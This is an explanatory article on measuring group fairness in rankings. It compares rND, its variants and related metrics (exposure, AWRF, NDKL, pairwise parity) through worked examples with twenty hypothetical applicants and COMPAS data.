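# Disparate impact and disparate mistreatment in rankings: how rND and group-dependent pairwise accuracy work, and why they can disagree

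## Two ways a ranking can be unfair to a group

Fair ranking is the branch of machine-learning research that studies whether ordered lists of people or things treat groups fairly. Universities rank applicants, employers rank job-seekers and lenders rank borrowers. A list can be unfair to a group because few of the group's members appear near the top, which researchers call disparate impact. It can also be unfair because the program that produced it more often makes errors against that group, placing its good candidates below weaker ones from other groups, which researchers call disparate mistreatment. Disparate impact is usually measured by normalized discounted difference (rND), and disparate mistreatment by the gap in group-dependent pairwise accuracy (GPA). The same list can be fair by one measure and unfair by the other.

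### What a ranker takes in and gives out

A ranker is a program that scores every item in a set and sorts the set by score. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard setup, in which a query supplies a set of candidates, such as everyone who has applied for one post. Each candidate has features x, such as exam marks and years of experience, and a relevance label y. The ranker is a function f that turns features into a number, and it lists the candidates in descending order of f(x). Comparisons make sense only within a query, so applicants for different posts are not ranked against each other.

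The relevance label is a recorded judgement of how much an item deserves a high place in the ranking. It can be a 1 if a user clicked on a search result and a 0 if nobody did, a quality rating, or a position in a reference ranking. The ranker learns from labels during training, then ranks new candidates without them. Counting its errors means comparing its rankings with the labels, which requires treating the labels as true.

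*Fair pairwise learning to rank* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2020) tested rankers on several datasets, one of which consists of criminal defendants. The label in that dataset is a risk score from COMPAS, a program built to help US judges decide whether a person is likely to reoffend. Journalists had already accused COMPAS of giving Black people scores that were too high, which its maker disputes. A ranker that reproduced the scores exactly would count as making no errors on this dataset, even if the journalists are right.

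Checking whether a ranking is unfair to a group requires knowing who belongs to that group, whether or not the ranker has group membership as a feature. The protected group is the one whose treatment is in question. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, define it by a shared characteristic that must not be a basis for discrimination, such as race, gender or disability status in the US. For simplicity, they consider one characteristic at a time and divide everyone into members and non-members. Here, the protected group is group A and everyone else is group B.

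A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the favourable label. Two groups can have different base rates because their members really differ or because whoever assigned the labels was biased, and the base rates alone don't show which.

The definitions of disparate impact and disparate mistreatment come from settings with yes-or-no outcomes, such as a bank's loan decisions, so they need some adaptation for rankings. A ranking has no fixed line between good and bad outcomes, which makes it harder to compare how groups fare. Yang and Stoyanovich point out that a place in the top 5 is at least as good as a place in the top 10, which is at least as good as a place in the top 20. Seventh place gets a candidate an interview if the employer interviews the top ten people, but not if she interviews only the top five.

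### Where the two terms come from

Disparate impact comes from American employment law. In the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), Black employees of a North Carolina power station challenged a rule that kept most of them in its lowest-paid department. To transfer out, a worker needed a high-school diploma or passing scores on two aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had never studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to job performance. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless business necessity justifies them, whatever the employer intended. The opinion does not use the phrase "disparate impact". The Court used it six years later, in a footnote to *Teamsters v.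 United States*, to distinguish such cases from "disparate treatment", where an employer treats people worse because of their race, religion or sex and proof of motive is critical. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) applied the doctrine to data mining. Computer scientists still use the term, although federal agencies, including the Education Department (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), are backing away from the doctrine.

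In computing the term has a narrower sense. A classifier is a program that gives each person a yes or a no. Write ŷ for its decision (1 for yes, 0 for no), y for the true label and z for the person's group. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, express the absence of disparate impact as an equal rate of yes decisions:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = B)

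The true label y does not occur in this condition, and neither does business necessity. Zafar and colleagues then added disparate mistreatment as a new notion, for situations in which the truth about each decision is available. A classifier is free of it if it errs at the same rate in both groups:

P(ŷ ≠ y | z = A) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = B)

This version lumps all errors together. A false negative is a no to someone who deserved a yes, and a false positive is a yes to someone who deserved a no. Either kind can have a condition to itself:

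Equal false negative rates: P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 1, z = A) = P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 1, z = B)

Equal false positive rates: P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 0, z = A) = P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 0, z = B)

Disparate treatment is a separate notion, in which the decision changes when a person's group changes and everything else about them stays the same. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019) gives statistical parity and demographic parity as other names for the notion behind disparate impact, and equality of opportunity and predictive equality as names for the one behind disparate mistreatment.

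Zafar and colleagues illustrate the difference with six imaginary pedestrians, three men and three women, and classifiers that decide whom the police should stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Two of the men and two of the women are armed. One classifier stops two men and two women, so it has no disparate impact. It stops both armed men, but among the women it stops the unarmed one and misses one of the two who are armed. Its false positive rate is 0 for men and 1 for women, and its false negative rate is 0 for men and 0.5 for women. Another classifier also stops two people in each group, but in both groups it misses one armed person and stops the unarmed one. Its error rates are the same for men and women, so it has neither disparate impact nor disparate mistreatment, even though it is wrong about four of the six people.

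The pedestrians are an easy case, because the men and the women have the same base rate. Take instead twenty job applicants, ten in group A and ten in group B, of whom four in group A and eight in group B are qualified. The base rates are 0.4 and 0.8. A screening program that invites exactly the twelve qualified applicants makes no mistakes, so it has no disparate mistreatment, and it invites 40% of group A and 80% of group B. Now suppose that the employer wants equal numbers and the program invites the best six from each group. Sorting its decisions by whether the applicant was qualified and whether the program invited them gives four cells for each group:

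| Decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and invited (true positive) | 4 | 6 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negative) | 0 | 2 |
| Unqualified and invited (false positive) | 2 | 0 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negative) | 4 | 2 |

The invitation rate is now 6 in 10 for both groups, so there is no longer any disparate impact. The false negative rate is 0 out of 4 in group A and 2 out of 8 in group B. The false positive rate is 2 out of 6 in group A and 0 out of 2 in group B. The overall error rate is 2 in 10 for both groups, so checking it alone would miss that the mistakes gave interviews to people in group A and denied them to people in group B.

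It matters which errors are counted. Zafar and colleagues suggest equal false positive rates for decisions about jailing people before trial, where locking up an innocent person is the worse mistake, and equal false negative rates for loans, where the concern is turning down deserving applicants. They also describe two rates based on the program's decisions instead of the true labels: the share of yes decisions that are wrong and the share of no decisions that are wrong. They cite results by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and co-workers, which imply that a classifier that makes mistakes cannot in general equalise all of these rates when base rates differ between groups.

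Zafar and colleagues argue that the choice between the two notions depends on the labels. When police search a pedestrian, they find out whether there was a weapon, so errors can be counted, and requiring proportional outcomes could penalise people who deserved better. The two qualified members of group B who lost their interviews to unqualified members of group A are an example of what Zafar and colleagues call reverse discrimination. In hiring and lending, though, the labels are often past human decisions that may be biased, and there they find disparate impact the more appealing notion, for a reason *Griggs* illustrates. If the high-school diploma had been used as the label for "qualified", the diploma rule would have had an error rate of zero in both groups.

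### From yes and no to an ordered list

Yang and Stoyanovich adapted disparate impact to rankings by cutting the list at a position i, treating the top i people as those who got a yes, and comparing the protected group's share of the top i with its share of the whole list. At any one cut-off, requiring these shares to match is equivalent to the classifier condition that the group's selection rate equal the overall rate. If a group has n of the N people on the list and a of the top i places, its selection rate is a/n and the overall rate is i/N. These rates are equal exactly when a/i = n/N, meaning that the group's share of the top i matches its share of the list.

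Yang and Stoyanovich give an example that ranks ten people by income, five of them women. The women are first, fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth, so they hold two of the top five places, a share of 0.4, compared with 0.5 in the whole list. No single cut-off is the right one, so their measure, rND, repeats this comparison at several cut-offs and gives more weight to those nearer the top. The result doesn't depend on whether the people near the top deserve to be there.

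Disparate mistreatment has to be measured differently, because the order of two items in a ranking can be right or wrong, but a single item can't. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore treat a ranking as a series of small classification problems, each of which is to decide which of two items goes first. The label determines the correct answer, and the ranker gets the pair right or wrong.

Narasimhan and colleagues give the example of ranking restaurants for students who prefer cheap ones, where the ranker should be fair to French and Mexican restaurants. We could require that a French restaurant rank above a Mexican one as often as the reverse, whatever their prices. This is a pairwise counterpart of the rule against disparate impact, and it ignores the labels. We could instead require that the ranker place a cheap French restaurant above an expensive Mexican one as reliably as it places a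 cheap Mexican restaurant above an expensive French one. This requirement uses the labels to determine which pairs count and which restaurant in each pair should rank higher. Narasimhan and colleagues call it pairwise equal opportunity, and the accuracies it compares are the group-dependent pairwise accuracies.

Comparing pairs also partly removes the need to choose between error rates. A wrongly ordered pair puts one item too low and the other too high, so a false negative for one group is a false positive for the other. Narasimhan and colleagues note that the distinction between the two kinds of error disappears when all the pairwise accuracies must be equal.

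Cerrato and colleagues describe rND as a generalisation of disparate impact to rankings, and the difference in pairwise accuracy between groups as a continuation of disparate mistreatment. They score the same rankers on both measures. Their definition of a protected group goes further than Yang and Stoyanovich's, in that a group is protected when people know or suspect that the data about it are biased. This definition makes any count of errors problematic, because the labels used to identify errors are part of the data known or suspected to be biased.

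### The twenty applicants as a ranking

An employer could also rank the twenty applicants from the screening example instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Group A, the protected group, still has four qualified members out of ten, and group B has eight out of ten. Each applicant is labeled only as qualified or unqualified, so all qualified applicants count as equally good.

List 1 puts all the qualified applicants first, in the pattern B, B, A repeated four times. The unqualified applicants follow in the order A, A, A, B, A, A, A, B. An employer would get List 2 by ranking each group separately, with qualified members first, and then alternating between the groups, starting with group B. In the table, a plus sign means qualified and a minus sign means unqualified.

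| Position | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B+ | B+ |
| 2 | B+ | A+ |
| 3 | A+ | B+ |
| 4 | B+ | A+ |
| 5 | B+ | B+ |
| 6 | A+ | A+ |
| 7 | B+ | B+ |
| 8 | B+ | A+ |
| 9 | A+ | B+ |
| 10 | B+ | A− |
| 11 | B+ | B+ |
| 12 | A+ | A− |
| 13 | A− | B+ |
| 14 | A− | A− |
| 15 | A− | B+ |
| 16 | B− | A− |
| 17 | A− | B− |
| 18 | A− | A− |
| 19 | A− | B− |
| 20 | B− | A− |

Within each group, both lists place every qualified applicant above every unqualified one. They differ only in how they interleave group A with group B.

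## How rND measures disparate impact

Yang and Stoyanovich built normalized discounted difference from the gap between the protected group's share of the top i and its share of the whole list. As before, the group has n of the N people on the list. Write a(i) for the number of its members in the top i. Then:

rND = (1/Z) × Σ (1/log₂ i) × |a(i)/i − n/N|

Σ means a sum over the chosen cut-offs, and the vertical bars turn a negative gap into a positive one. Dividing by log₂ i gives less weight to cut-offs further down the list. The normaliser Z is the highest value the sum can reach for a list of this length with this many protected members, so rND stays between 0 and 1. A list scores 0 if the protected group's share of the places at every cut-off equals its share of the whole list.

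### The twenty applicants, line by line

Group A makes up half of the twenty applicants, so parity means a share of 0.5. With cut-offs every four places, List 1 gives:

| Cut-off i | Group A in top i | Share | Gap from 0.5 | Weight 1/log₂ i | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.279 | 0.046 |
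| 16 | 7 | 0.438 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.231 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.270. To get Z, we need the most unequal list possible, which here puts all ten members of group A at the bottom:

| Cut-off i | Group A in top i | Share | Gap from 0.5 | Weight 1/log₂ i | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
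| 12 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.279 | 0.093 |
| 16 | 6 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.231 | 0 |

This column adds up to 0.541, so List 1 has an rND of 0.270/0.541 = 0.50. The list gets this poor score even though it contains no errors, because fewer members of group A are qualified.

List 2 alternates between the groups. Its top 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 contain 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 members of group A. Group A's share is 0.5 each time, so all five gaps are 0 and rND is 0.

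### Cut-offs and weights

Yang and Stoyanovich placed their cut-offs at 10, 20, 30 and so on. On a list of twenty, that leaves only the top 10 to examine, because the last cut-off includes everyone and its gap is always 0. List 1 has three members of group A in its top 10, which gives a gap of 0.2. The worst possible gap is 0.5, so its rND would be 0.40 instead of 0.50. A list that began with five people from group B followed by five from group A would score a perfect 0.

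The order of people between two cut-offs doesn't affect rND either. If the highest-placed member of group A in List 1 moved from third place to first, every line of the table would stay the same.

Other researchers have picked very different cut-offs. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025), a paper on search results, uses 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (2021) uses every position from 1 to 5, because systems in the task it studies are judged on their first five results. This makes rND values from the two papers hard to compare.

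Using a cut-off at every position adds gaps that no ranking can avoid. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, point out that if the target is an even split, the first position always shows a gap of 0.5, whichever group holds it. Every later odd cut-off has an unavoidable but smaller gap, because three or five places can't be divided equally between two groups. List 2 alternates as evenly as a list with ten members of each group can, but with cut-offs at every position from the second onwards, its rND would be about 0.09.

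The formula is also undefined at the first position, because it divides by the logarithm of 1, which is 0. In *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) nevertheless list 1 among their cut-offs for a close relative of rND with the same weights. Some later papers avoid the problem by dividing by log₂(i + 1) instead.

The logarithm comes from normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a standard score for how well a list puts relevant items first. Yang and Stoyanovich borrowed it to express the idea that fairness matters more in the top 10 than in the top 100. The weight falls slowly, from 0.30 at the 10th place to 0.15 at the 100th and 0.10 at the 1,000th. In a list of 1,000 with cut-offs every 10 places, the ten cut-offs within the top 100 account for only about 16% of the total weight, although the people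 in those places count again at every later cut-off. An employer who will interview five people might reasonably want weights that fall much faster. List 1 would score 0.50 with any set of weights, because each of its gaps is exactly half the worst possible gap.

### The dropped sign

rND uses the absolute value of the gap, so it counts having too many protected people near the top as unfair, just like having too few. Suppose the employer swaps the group B applicant in third place on List 2 with the group A applicant in sixth, both of whom are qualified. Group A now has three of the top four places, a gap of 0.25. rND rises from 0 to 0.23, which is a worse score, even though the swap helped group A, the protected group.

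rND treats a surplus and a shortage of the same size alike, because both depart from parity. This also stops a surplus at one cut-off from cancelling a shortage at another. But the score doesn't show which group is under-represented. If every A in List 1 became a B and every B an A, rND would still be 0.50.

Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, compared eleven fairness measures against thirteen properties one might expect of them. One is that the score should show which group is disadvantaged, and rND's does not. Another is that moving a protected candidate above an equally or less relevant candidate from the other group should always improve the score, but the swap in List 2 shows that this is not always true of rND. Removing the vertical bars would let the score show which group is disadvantaged, but Schumacher and colleagues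 warn that it might then no longer stay within fixed limits. They also understand why the designers included the bars, since a program that learns by minimising a score needs the fairest list to have the lowest score. Measures based on exposure, the attention that readers presumably give each position, do show which group is disadvantaged.

Anyone who reports rND can easily solve this problem by printing the shares next to it. The table for List 1 shows that group A is under-represented at every cut-off but the last.

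### Scores that arise by chance

A shuffled list favours neither group, but it rarely scores 0. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the twenty applicants for the top four places, and only 2,025 of them take two people from each group, so 58% of shuffled lists show a gap at the first cut-off. The gap is 0.25 in 2,400 of the 4,845 cases and 0.5 in 420, so the average gap is 0.167. The averages at the next three cut-offs are 0.105, 0.070 and 0.042. Weighting the four averages, adding them and dividing by Z gives an average rND of 0.27 for a shuffled list. About 12% of shuffled lists score 0.50 or more, as List 1 does.

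For a short list, it therefore makes sense to compare rND with the score of a shuffled list rather than with 0. Schumacher and colleagues argue more generally that random rankings should score as fair on average, and that rND can't do this because 0 is its lowest possible score, so every chance deviation pushes the average above 0.

This problem is smaller in longer lists with wider-spaced cut-offs. Gezici and colleagues think this is one reason Yang and Stoyanovich used steps of ten. They note that the original tests used datasets of 1,000 and about 7,000 people. Gezici and colleagues had only ten search results per query, and they designed new measures instead of using rND.

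### Two versions of the normaliser

Yang and Stoyanovich define Z as the highest possible value of the sum. Cerrato and colleagues also describe it as the maximum, but they calculate it from a dummy list with all the protected people at the end. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) and *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows* (2022) follow the same procedure. The two versions of Z agree when the groups are the same size but differ when the protected group is a minority, because a small group can exceed its share by much more than it can fall short.

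In a list of twenty people, four of whom belong to the protected group, the group's overall share is 0.2. If all four are at the top, the group's share of the top 4 is 1, a gap of 0.8 from its overall share, but if they are at the bottom, its share of the top 4 is 0 and the gap is only 0.2.

| Cut-off i | Gap, minority first | Gap, minority last |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
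| 12 | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.550 | 0.272 |

The true maximum is 0.550, but Cerrato and colleagues' procedure gives a Z of 0.272, so the list with the minority first has an rND of 2.02. Their charts plot 1 − rND, so such a list would appear below zero. This would matter in practice only if a ranker pushed a minority well above its share, which a method that tries to help a minority could do.

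Using the true maximum has a drawback too, because it can understate unfairness to small groups. The list with the minority last, which treats the group as badly as any list can, gets an rND of 0.272/0.550 = 0.50. If the group made up half of the candidates, putting it last would give an rND of 1. Schumacher and colleagues tested this on lists of 100 people, varying the protected share from 10% to 90%, and found that putting the smaller group last always looked fairer than putting the larger group last. They urge caution because the groups that already face discrimination are often small minorities.

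They also kept the protected share at 30% and varied the length of the list from 20 to 500. The score for a ranking that puts the protected group last changed with the length, so they advise against comparing scores between lists that differ in length or group size. rND has only one of their thirteen properties, staying between fixed limits, and it lacks that one too when it uses the protected-last version of Z.

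Both versions are arithmetically valid. If the only concern is that a minority might be ranked at the bottom, the protected-last version has an advantage because a score of 1 means the worst case for that group. A paper needs to state which version it uses, because when the group makes up 20% of the list, the same ranking can score about twice as high under one as under the other.

### rKL and rRD

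Yang and Stoyanovich proposed two variants of rND that measure the gap differently but keep the same cut-offs, weights and normaliser.

The first is normalized discounted KL-divergence (rKL). Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of proportions P is from another set Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P × log(P/Q)

Here P contains the groups' shares of the top i, Q contains their shares of the whole list, and the sum runs over the groups. Group A makes up a quarter of the top 4 of List 1 and group B makes up three quarters, while each makes up half of the whole list. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.131. If the top 4 contained nobody from group A, the divergence would be ln 2 = 0.693. So a gap half as large as the worst one produces a divergence less than a fifth as large. Over all the cut-offs, List 1 has an rKL of 0.19,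 compared with an rND of 0.50.

Unlike rND, rKL is smooth, which helps programs that use gradients to improve a ranking. The absolute value in rND creates a sharp corner at perfect parity, where the gradient is undefined. rKL also works unchanged for three or more groups, while rND handles only two. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey co-written by Yang and Stoyanovich, calls rKL the most promising of the three measures for these two reasons. However, rKL is no better than rND at showing which of two groups of equal size is at a disadvantage, and Gezici and colleagues note that it tends to give large values on small samples.

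The normaliser is an even bigger issue for rKL than for rND. For a group that makes up 20% of a list, the divergence is ln 5 = 1.61 when the group fills the whole top 4 and ln 1.25 = 0.22 when it is absent, a ratio of about seven to one. Pelegrina and Pelissari describe the worst case as the protected group being all last or all first, but these are equally bad only when the groups are the same size. Their formula for Z assumes that the smallest group fills the top of the list at every cut-off, which is impossible once a cut-off exceeds the size of that group. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) supports the view that the worst case puts the smallest group first. Its upper limit for NDKL, a related measure that adds up the same divergence over every position, comes from the list that starts with the rarest group.

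The second variant, normalized discounted ratio (rRD), compares the number of protected people with the number of others rather than with the total. In the whole list this ratio is 10/10 = 1. If the top 4 contains one member of group A, the ratio is 1/3 and the gap is 0.67. If it contains three, the ratio is 3 and the gap is 2. The same imbalance counts three times as much when it favours group A.

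If the top 4 consists entirely of group A, the ratio would be 4/0, which is undefined. Yang and Stoyanovich set any such fraction to 0, which is also the ratio when group A is absent from the top 4. The gap is therefore 1 in both cases, smaller than when group A holds three of the four places. Yang and Stoyanovich conclude that rRD makes sense only if the protected group is at most half of the population and the ranking doesn't favour it.

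### Tests on artificial lists and on COMPAS

To see how the three measures behave, Yang and Stoyanovich wrote a program that generates rankings with varying degrees of unfairness. It splits a ranking into two queues, one for the protected group and one for everybody else, each in its original order. It then builds a new list by repeatedly taking the person at the front of one of the queues, choosing the protected queue with a probability f that the researcher sets. When one queue is empty, the program adds the rest of the other. With f = 0, everyone outside the protected group comes first, and with f = 1 the protected group does.

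They ran the program on lists of 1,000 items with 200, 500 or 800 protected members. rND was lowest when f matched the protected group's share of the list, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and rose on either side. rKL and rRD had the same minima. rKL's curve was smoother than rND's, but rRD's values were not meaningful with 800 protected members or when f was above 0.5. These results confirm that rND responds to the proportion in which a list mixes two groups. The experiment doesn't test whether the right members of each group come first, because the program never changes the order within a group.

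Yang and Stoyanovich then used the COMPAS records of nearly 7,000 criminal defendants, 51% of them Black and 19% of them women. They ranked the defendants by the COMPAS score for reoffending, by a separate score for violent reoffending, and by number of prior arrests.

| Ranked by | rND, race | rKL, race | rND, gender | rRD, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism score | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
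| Violent recidivism score | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Prior arrests | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

For gender, rKL was between 0.01 and 0.02 in all three rankings. The table has no rRD for race because Black defendants are just over half of the dataset.

Ranking by prior arrests scores 0.23 on rND and 0.04 on rKL. Yang and Stoyanovich remark that it looks much more unfair by rND, but the two measures don't necessarily disagree about it. For small gaps, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap, so rKL will be far below rND on any mildly uneven list, as it was on List 1. Both measures give the prior-arrests ranking a much lower value than the rankings by the two risk scores.

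The COMPAS list runs from the highest risk to the lowest, so the ranking would harm Black defendants by placing too many of them near the top. rND captures this overrepresentation because it ignores the sign of the difference between a group's share of the top ranks and its share of the whole list. But rND would also be 0.44 if Black defendants were equally concentrated at the low-risk end, so the score alone can't support the claim that COMPAS is biased against them.

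The scores of 0.15 for gender and 0.44 for race are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the rankings are three times as unequal by race as by gender. If Z is the true maximum, a list with all the women at the bottom would score only about 0.5, because women are a small minority in the data, while a list with all the Black defendants at the bottom would score close to 1. Relative to these worst cases, the gap between the gender and race scores is smaller than it looks.

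### Who holds the places

The only facts rND uses about each candidate are their position and their group. Its target is the group's share of the list, so it can't detect whether somebody kept members of the group off the list beforehand. If an employer discarded half of group A's applications before ranking the rest, the target for group A would fall.

Relevance labels have no effect on rND either. Suppose that the employer keeps List 2 as it is for group B but reverses the order of group A, so that its unqualified members come first. The result, List 4, is:

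B+, A−, B+, A−, B+, A−, B+, A−, B+, A−, B+, A−, B+, A+, B+, A+, B−, A+, B−, A+

The four qualified members of group A are in places 2, 4, 6 and 8 in List 2 and in places 14, 16, 18 and 20 in List 4. If the employer interviews the top ten, group A gets five interviews from either list. Four of the five go to qualified people if the employer uses List 2, but all five go to unqualified people if it uses List 4. The top 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 of List 4 still contain 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 members of group A, so List 4 has an rND of 0, the same as List 2.

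Gezici and colleagues raise a similar objection about web searches on controversial topics. A page from one political side that is irrelevant to the question still counts towards that side's share of the results, even though it doesn't help give the reader a balanced view.

rND checks only whether a ranking mixes the groups in the right proportions. Its designers did not mean it to judge who in a group deserves to come first. *Fairness in Ranking* explains that the approach treats score differences between groups as a product of earlier discrimination, but still orders the members of each group by score. It considers a ranking fair if it then mixes the groups in the right proportions. List 2 does both, but List 4 breaks the score order within groups, which rND does not check.

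## Other measures of a group's share of the top

Most alternatives to rND give each position a weight and compare how much weight each group receives. They differ mainly in how fast the weights fall from the top of the list to the bottom, and this difference alone can produce conflicting results for the same list.

### Selection rate at one cut-off

The simplest measure is each group's selection rate at a single cut-off, the top k. If an employer interviews the first ten people on List 1, the rates are 0.3 for group A and 0.7 for group B. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a version that LinkedIn used for its recruiter search:

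Skew@k = ln(group's share of the top k / desired share)

With a desired share of one half, group A's skew in the top ten of List 1 is ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51. A negative value means the group is under-represented.

A single cut-off makes sense when everyone above it gets the same thing and everyone below it gets nothing. Hiring software is often judged by a single cut-off. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes checking whether candidates stay in the top k when their demographic details change, then comparing how often members of each group stay there. But selection rates ignore the order within the top k, and Geyik and colleagues warn that skew has to be computed at several values of k to show the full extent of bias.

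### Exposure

Recruiters who scroll down a list until they lose interest have no fixed cut-off. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, therefore compare exposure, the attention that each position is assumed to receive. If v(j) is the attention paid to position j, a group's average exposure is:

Exposure(G) = (1/|G|) × Σ v(j)

The sum runs over the positions of the group's members, and |G| is the size of the group. Singh and Joachims use v(j) = 1/log(1 + j), the discount from nDCG. With logarithms to base 2, group A's average exposure in List 1 is 0.29 and group B's is 0.41, a ratio of 0.70.

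Their main example has six applicants for a software job, three men and three women. The men's relevance scores are 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women's are 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts the men first, which gives them an average exposure of 0.71, compared with 0.39 for the women. A difference of 0.03 in average relevance has cost the women 45% of the exposure that the men get. (Singh and Joachims put the loss at 30%, but their formula gives 45%.)

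Equal exposure is often impossible in a single list, because somebody has to come first. In List 2, group B leads every pair, so average exposure is 0.33 for group A and 0.38 for group B. Singh and Joachims avoid this problem by choosing at random among several rankings and requiring only that exposure be equal on average. If the employer tossed a coin to decide which group led the pairs in List 2, both groups would have the same expected exposure.

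### How steeply attention falls

Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, object to the logarithm. It falls so slowly that in a list of 100 results, the last eight together count for more than the first. It also assumes that people read every kind of list in the same way, although a recruiter may look at dozens of CVs and a person searching the web may look at two or three results. They prefer a curve with an adjustable steepness λ:

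w(j) ∝ λ(1 − λ)^(j − 1)

In a long list, the average reader sees about 1/λ results. The weights are scaled to add up to 1, so the sum of the weights at a group's positions is the group's share of all the attention. Sapiezynski and colleagues compare this with the group's share of the candidates. Raj and Ekstrand (2020) named this approach attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*.

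Group A makes up half of List 1, so at parity it would get 0.5 of the attention. It gets 0.39 if λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.11, and 0.14 if λ is 0.5, a gap of 0.36. Its share is smaller when λ is 0.5 because the first two places then get three quarters of the attention, and group B holds both.

Sapiezynski and colleagues treat a gap as unfair if it exceeds one standard error. For a list of twenty with equal groups, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/20) = 0.11. List 1 narrowly passes with λ = 0.1 and fails badly with λ = 0.5. This allowance for chance makes the test lenient on short lists.

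The researchers also applied the method to 672 lists of 100 profiles from a dating site. White profiles made up 48% of the profiles on average but came first in 54% of the lists, while Black profiles were over-represented in the other high places. The direction of a bias can depend on how people read the list. With the steepest attention curves, more lists were unfair to Black users than to others, but when the researchers assumed that people look at 30% to 45% of the profiles on average, more lists gave Black users extra attention. The researchers inferred race from photographs with commercial software and say that they are demonstrating a method, not accusing the site of bias.

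### Pairwise statistical parity

In their restaurant example, Narasimhan and colleagues describe a condition that ignores prices and requires each group to come first equally often. They call it pairwise statistical parity and suggest it for cases where the groups are too different to compare sensibly, or where the labelers weren't expert enough to compare members of different groups. Schumacher and colleagues turn it into a score, the share of pairs the protected group wins minus the share it loses. The score runs from −1, when the whole protected group is last, to 1, when it is first.

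The twenty applicants form 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs. In List 1, the member of group A in third place is above eight members of group B, the one in sixth place is above six, and so on, for a total of 29 pairs. The member of group B is higher in the other 71, so the score is 0.29 − 0.71 = −0.42.

This is equivalent to comparing average positions. Group A's average position in List 1 is 12.6 and group B's is 8.4. Dividing the difference of −4.2 by half the list's length gives −0.42 again. Pairwise parity is therefore an exposure measure whose weights fall by the same amount from each position to the next, so moving from 20th place to 19th counts as much as moving from second to first.

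### NDKL

Geyik and colleagues wanted one number for the whole list as well as the skew at each cut-off. Their normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL) uses the same divergence as rKL, but at every position:

NDKL = (1/Z) × Σ D(P(i)‖Q) / log₂(i + 1)

P(i) contains the groups' shares of the top i, Q contains their desired shares, and Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(i + 1). List 1 has an NDKL of 0.21. More than three quarters of this comes from the first two positions, where group A's share is 0.

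Z is not the maximum of the sum, so NDKL doesn't range from 0 to 1. For these twenty applicants, the best possible score is 0.10, which List 2 achieves, and the worst is 0.49. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that NDKL, like rND, can't show which group is under-represented, and that it is harder to interpret than skew.

| Measure | Parity | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates in the top 10, A and B | equal | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
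| Average exposure, A and B | equal | 0.29 and 0.41 | 0.33 and 0.38 |
| A's share of attention, λ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| A's share of attention, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise statistical parity | 0 | −0.42 | −0.10 |
| NDKL | 0 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| rND, cut-offs every four places | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Skew depends on the desired share as well as the formula. Geyik and colleagues let the user choose this share, and one of their examples bases it on the make-up of the qualified candidates. Group A has four of the twelve qualified applicants, so its desired share would be one third. It holds exactly one third of the top 3, 6, 9 and 12 places in List 1, so its skew at each of these cut-offs is 0. Skew can therefore depend on the labels through the desired share, even though its formula does not use them.

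### Singh and Joachims's "disparate impact"

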